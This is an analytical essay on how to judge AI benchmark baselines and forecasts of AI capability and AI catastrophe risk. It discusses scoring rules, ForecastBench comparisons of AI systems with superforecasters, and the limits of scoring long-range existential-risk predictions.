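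Developers still had much of this to do in spring 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from that spring with the whole standard, not just its items on human baselines. Many details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

The RNA task shows what most of these items look like in practice. The last two rows go beyond the standard's list.

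| Item | In the RNA task |
|---|---|
| Number of people | 57 |
| Who they were | Leading US candidates in machine learning and biology, tested since 2018 |
| Conditions | Two to three hours at most for people; two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens for models |
| Statistics compared | The model's mean over eight attempts, against the 75th percentile and the best person |
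| Differences from the AI test | No human comparison for the version with graded reports and 24 hours |
| Uncertainty in the percentile | The 75th percentile of the sample could be the 63rd to 85th of the population |
| Individual scores | Needed to calculate any other percentile, or to compare the model with specialists only |

STREAM asks evaluators who have no human baseline to explain why and to supply another reference point. Anthropic supplied one for a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble correctly. No people had taken the test, so the company compared its models with a simple use of ESM-2, an existing AI model trained on protein sequences. Opus 5 beat that reference using only its own reasoning. This is evidence of skill beyond ESM-2, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 would rank among biologists.

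## Judge predictions about AI capability and AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute asked the panel about its own definition of AGI, described in the previous section. Some of the panel's forecasts about AI capability can already be checked, but its forecasts of catastrophe run to 2100, and even then the outcome may be weak evidence of who was right.

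In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI system would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

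The forecast was clearly too low, but how far off it was is less clear. According to a comment below the post, the test had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Five out of 15 has a 95% interval from about 12% to 62%, and the forecast of 14% equals about two problems. Experts don't always guess low. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low.

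### One outcome, three cut-offs

Suppose a cautious forecaster thinks that scores of 11%, 14% and 28% are equally likely, and a bold one thinks that 30%, 45% and 60% are. Suppose also that the best score at the end of 2026 is still 33%. A question writer who wants a yes-or-no answer has to choose a cut-off.

| Question | Answer | Cautious forecast | Bold forecast | Better Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
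| Above 10%? | Yes | 100% | 100% | Tie |
| Above 25%? | Yes | 33% | 100% | Bold |
| Above 40%? | No | 0% | 67% | Cautious |

The forecasts and the outcome are the same in every row, so which forecaster looks right depends only on the cut-off. The continuous ranked probability score avoids this problem because it covers every cut-off. It gives the cautious forecaster a penalty of 11.6 points and the bold one 7.3, so the bold forecast was better overall.

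The scorer still has to choose a scale. Time horizons tend to grow by doubling, and a score calculated in hours gives the range from 8 to 16 hours eight times the weight of the range from 1 to 2 hours. Taking logarithms first gives every doubling the same weight.

In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict METR's best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, this was nearly nine tenths of the growth that the median expert expected by December. A question with a cut-off of 3 hours would already have resolved "yes", making the experts look better than the public, while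 one with a cut-off of 3 hours 15 minutes would still have been open. If the horizon doubled again by December, all three medians would be more than 40% too low.

A question can also use many cut-offs at once. The Manifold prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has 18 between 6 and 50 hours. In one set of prices, the chance of exceeding the cut-off fell from 98% at 6 hours to 53% at 20 hours and 5% at 50 hours. This is close to a full distribution, with a median slightly above 20 hours. But a trader's 18 answers all depend on one outcome, so they are not 18 independent tests of skill. Averaging their Brier scores would also give too much weight to the range from 18 to 22 hours, which contains five cut-offs. And METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, where traders gave the result a 71% chance of falling.

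### When most answers are "no"

If 10% of the questions in a set resolve "yes", someone who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09. Always saying 50% gets 0.25, and always saying 0% gets 0.10. A score of 0.09 on such a set is no evidence that the forecaster can tell which questions are more likely to resolve "yes". On a set where half the answers are "yes", the best constant forecast gets 0.25, so a score of 0.15 would show skill.

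The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did no better than an algorithm that always predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. This result covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The institute attributes it partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm.

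Superforecasters and experts had nearly the same overall accuracy, but their accuracy differed on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
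| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The outcomes would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 if these four surprises were independent. But they probably had one common cause, faster progress in language models than either group expected, and counting them as a single surprise reduces the factor to about 3. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. So which group looks better depends on how many of the questions are about AI.

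### AI systems as forecasters

The institute also runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions about the future. Software generates the "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. The "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket.

New systems answer new questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable with those of people who answered in 2024. ForecastBench therefore reports difficulty-adjusted scores. Such adjustments usually treat each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.06 on questions where others average 0.05, and forecaster B averages 0.15 where others average 0.18. A has the better (lower) raw score, but A is 0.01 worse than the others and B is 0.03 better. This shows that B is more skilful only if the others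 were equally good on both sets, so the method needs forecasters who answered questions in both sets and whose ability didn't change in between.

The gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters on the adjusted scores has narrowed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave 0.101 for the best AI model in October 2025 and 0.081 for superforecasters. In January, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the gap at 0.017 and projected parity for November 2026. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. In one-sided tests of equal accuracy, the p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, about 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14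 for Google DeepMind's. A system truly equal to superforecasters would do at least as badly as DeepMind's about one time in seven, so these results don't rule out equality, but they don't establish it either.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human scores date from July 2024 and come from superforecasters who updated little and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. The institute accepts that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Early leads can also fade. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March,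 but three had fallen behind by April as more questions resolved. This is a reason for caution about the 17 entries ahead on that leaderboard in July.

A more serious problem is that AI systems can see the market's price on market questions and copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares forecasters with someone who just repeats the price. Of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none did better after allowing for the number of tests. The two that came closest to beating it were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median. Cassi's lead over superforecasters on market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment. The test also gives no evidence that the superforecasters added anything to the price.

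Metaculus avoids the difficulty adjustment by giving people and AI systems the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers 173 automated forecasters, or "bots", on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions and beat the ten leading bots. The bots were chosen by their final ranking, so they benefited somewhat from luck, which makes the professionals' win more convincing. These results suggest that the leading AI systems match the superforecasters' 2024 scores on ForecastBench but have not yet matched the best people working under good conditions.

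### A tenth of humanity, or nearly all of it

The 2022 tournament was mainly about forecasting disasters, and it offered prizes for accuracy and persuasion. It defined "catastrophe" as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" as a population below 5,000. Even a catastrophe may have no precedent, because the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population but took decades, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out.

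The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the AI figures come from a post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
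| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The threshold affects which danger seems greater. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, nearly twice their figure for AI. But they gave nuclear weapons a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI.

The threshold also affects which group seems more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the LEAP panel about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. The panels and dates differ, but anyone who describes superforecasters as relaxed about AI should state the threshold.

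Part of the gap between the groups may come from who took part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long been concerned about AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' medians for AI are based on only about 30 people.

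### What ten quiet years prove

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, under the first forecast and 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0%, under the second. If ten years pass without one, the evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of 99.0/90.4, or about 1.09. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would then put 52% on the lower one. The factor would be about 2.5 after a century without a catastrophe and would reach 20 after about 330 years.

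The tournament's forecasts are just as hard to separate this way. Experts gave a 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and superforecasters gave 0.01%. If none happens by then, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.003 times the probability the experts did. For a catastrophe by 2100, the experts gave 12% and the superforecasters 2.13%, so if none happens by that date, the ratio will still be only 1.11.

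A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence, favouring a forecast of 1% a year over one of 0.1% by a factor of ten. But that evidence would come only after the harm was done, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The experts also put most of the danger after 2030, so they would not have expected a catastrophe by now, and its absence is consistent with both camps' forecasts.

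### Substitutes for waiting

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. Researchers have since tried several ways around the problem.

One option is to score nearer or smaller events. The LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion is far more informative than a question about extinction. If such an event happens by 2050, the result will favour the experts' forecast of 62% over the public's 35% by a factor of 1.8, and if it doesn't, the result will favour the public's forecast by a factor of 1.7. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used an intermediate threshold of a million deaths. One of its forecasters first thought that some unlisted cause would very probably kill that many people in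 a year, but lowered the estimate on seeing that the World Health Organization's figures include only about ten causes of death on that scale.

The objection is that success in predicting small events may not carry over to large ones. Panelists mostly expected the smaller AI disaster to come from infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, and someone who correctly predicts a power failure could still be wrong about the end of civilisation. The tournament's follow-up gives this objection some support. Participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The study had at most 169 people, and luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions, so it could have missed a weak correlation. But these results give no reason to prefer the higher or the lower estimates.

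A nearer-term question is also useless for this purpose if both sides give the same answer. The people most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 of the tournament's shorter-range indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. It reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The odds differ by a factor of 208, so an indicator would have to be 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one to bring a sceptic up to 20%, and few near-term questions could be that decisive.

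Conditional questions help identify the source of a disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for AI extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times afterwards. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap, although there were just over 20 experts and medians don't combine exactly.

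Conditional forecasts can be scored only if the condition comes true and the outcome is known. They also depend on how the question describes the condition. In the 2026 survey, the median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Speed alone may not explain the difference, because panelists may associate rapid progress with other things, such as weaker regulation or an arms race.

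The tournament also paid people for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Scores are available immediately, and there is some evidence that people who do well at it are also more accurate on short-range questions. In the tournament, people who did well at it were less worried about AI. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring and 0.24% among experts in the top fifth, compared with 3% among all AI experts.

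There were only five experts in that top fifth. Superforecasters' advantage in reciprocal scoring came from predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other. Reciprocal scoring also can't detect an error that everyone shares. Before 2025, a participant could have earned a good reciprocal score on the Olympiad question by correctly predicting that superforecasters thought gold very unlikely, even though the superforecasters were wrong about AI. A commenter on the institute's announcement adds that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both have strong forecasting records, give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. These are only two examples, and the commenter admits they may be unrepresentative.

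Readers can easily mistake a forecast of opinion for a forecast of events. One LEAP question asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress. A forecaster who expects 23% of them to choose "rapid" may be certain that most will not choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario, and the institute corrected the error after readers objected.

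### Can anyone score these probabilities?

Some people would conclude that a probability of human extinction can't be scored at all, because there is one planet, no series of similar cases, and any outcome will be compatible with both 0.38% and 3%. On this view, the numbers express attitudes, and the decimal places make them look like measurements. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) ran the tournament and believe in its methods, but in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* they also acknowledge limits on what skilled forecasters can do with rare or unprecedented events. Neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. Karger and colleagues think participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since people risk less embarrassment when feedback is far away.

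The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from a survey of the public. Asking for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. An answer that depends so heavily on the format of the question can hardly reflect a settled belief. One of the institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be large enough to account for the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

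Defenders of these forecasts can reply that some errors can be found without scoring the final event. Some are visible at once, such as giving extinction a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. Others will show up in questions that resolve sooner, provided the two camps commit to different answers. Governments also have to decide how much to spend on preventing disasters, and any budget implies a guess about the probability, even if nobody states it. Karger and colleagues similarly stress that such methods could inform high-stakes debates.

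The sceptics are right about direct scoring, as the quiet years show, but that doesn't make all forecasts equally good. Indirect comparison is possible in principle, though it has so far settled very little. Its next large test comes in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, and if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of about 1.09, the same as ten quiet years.
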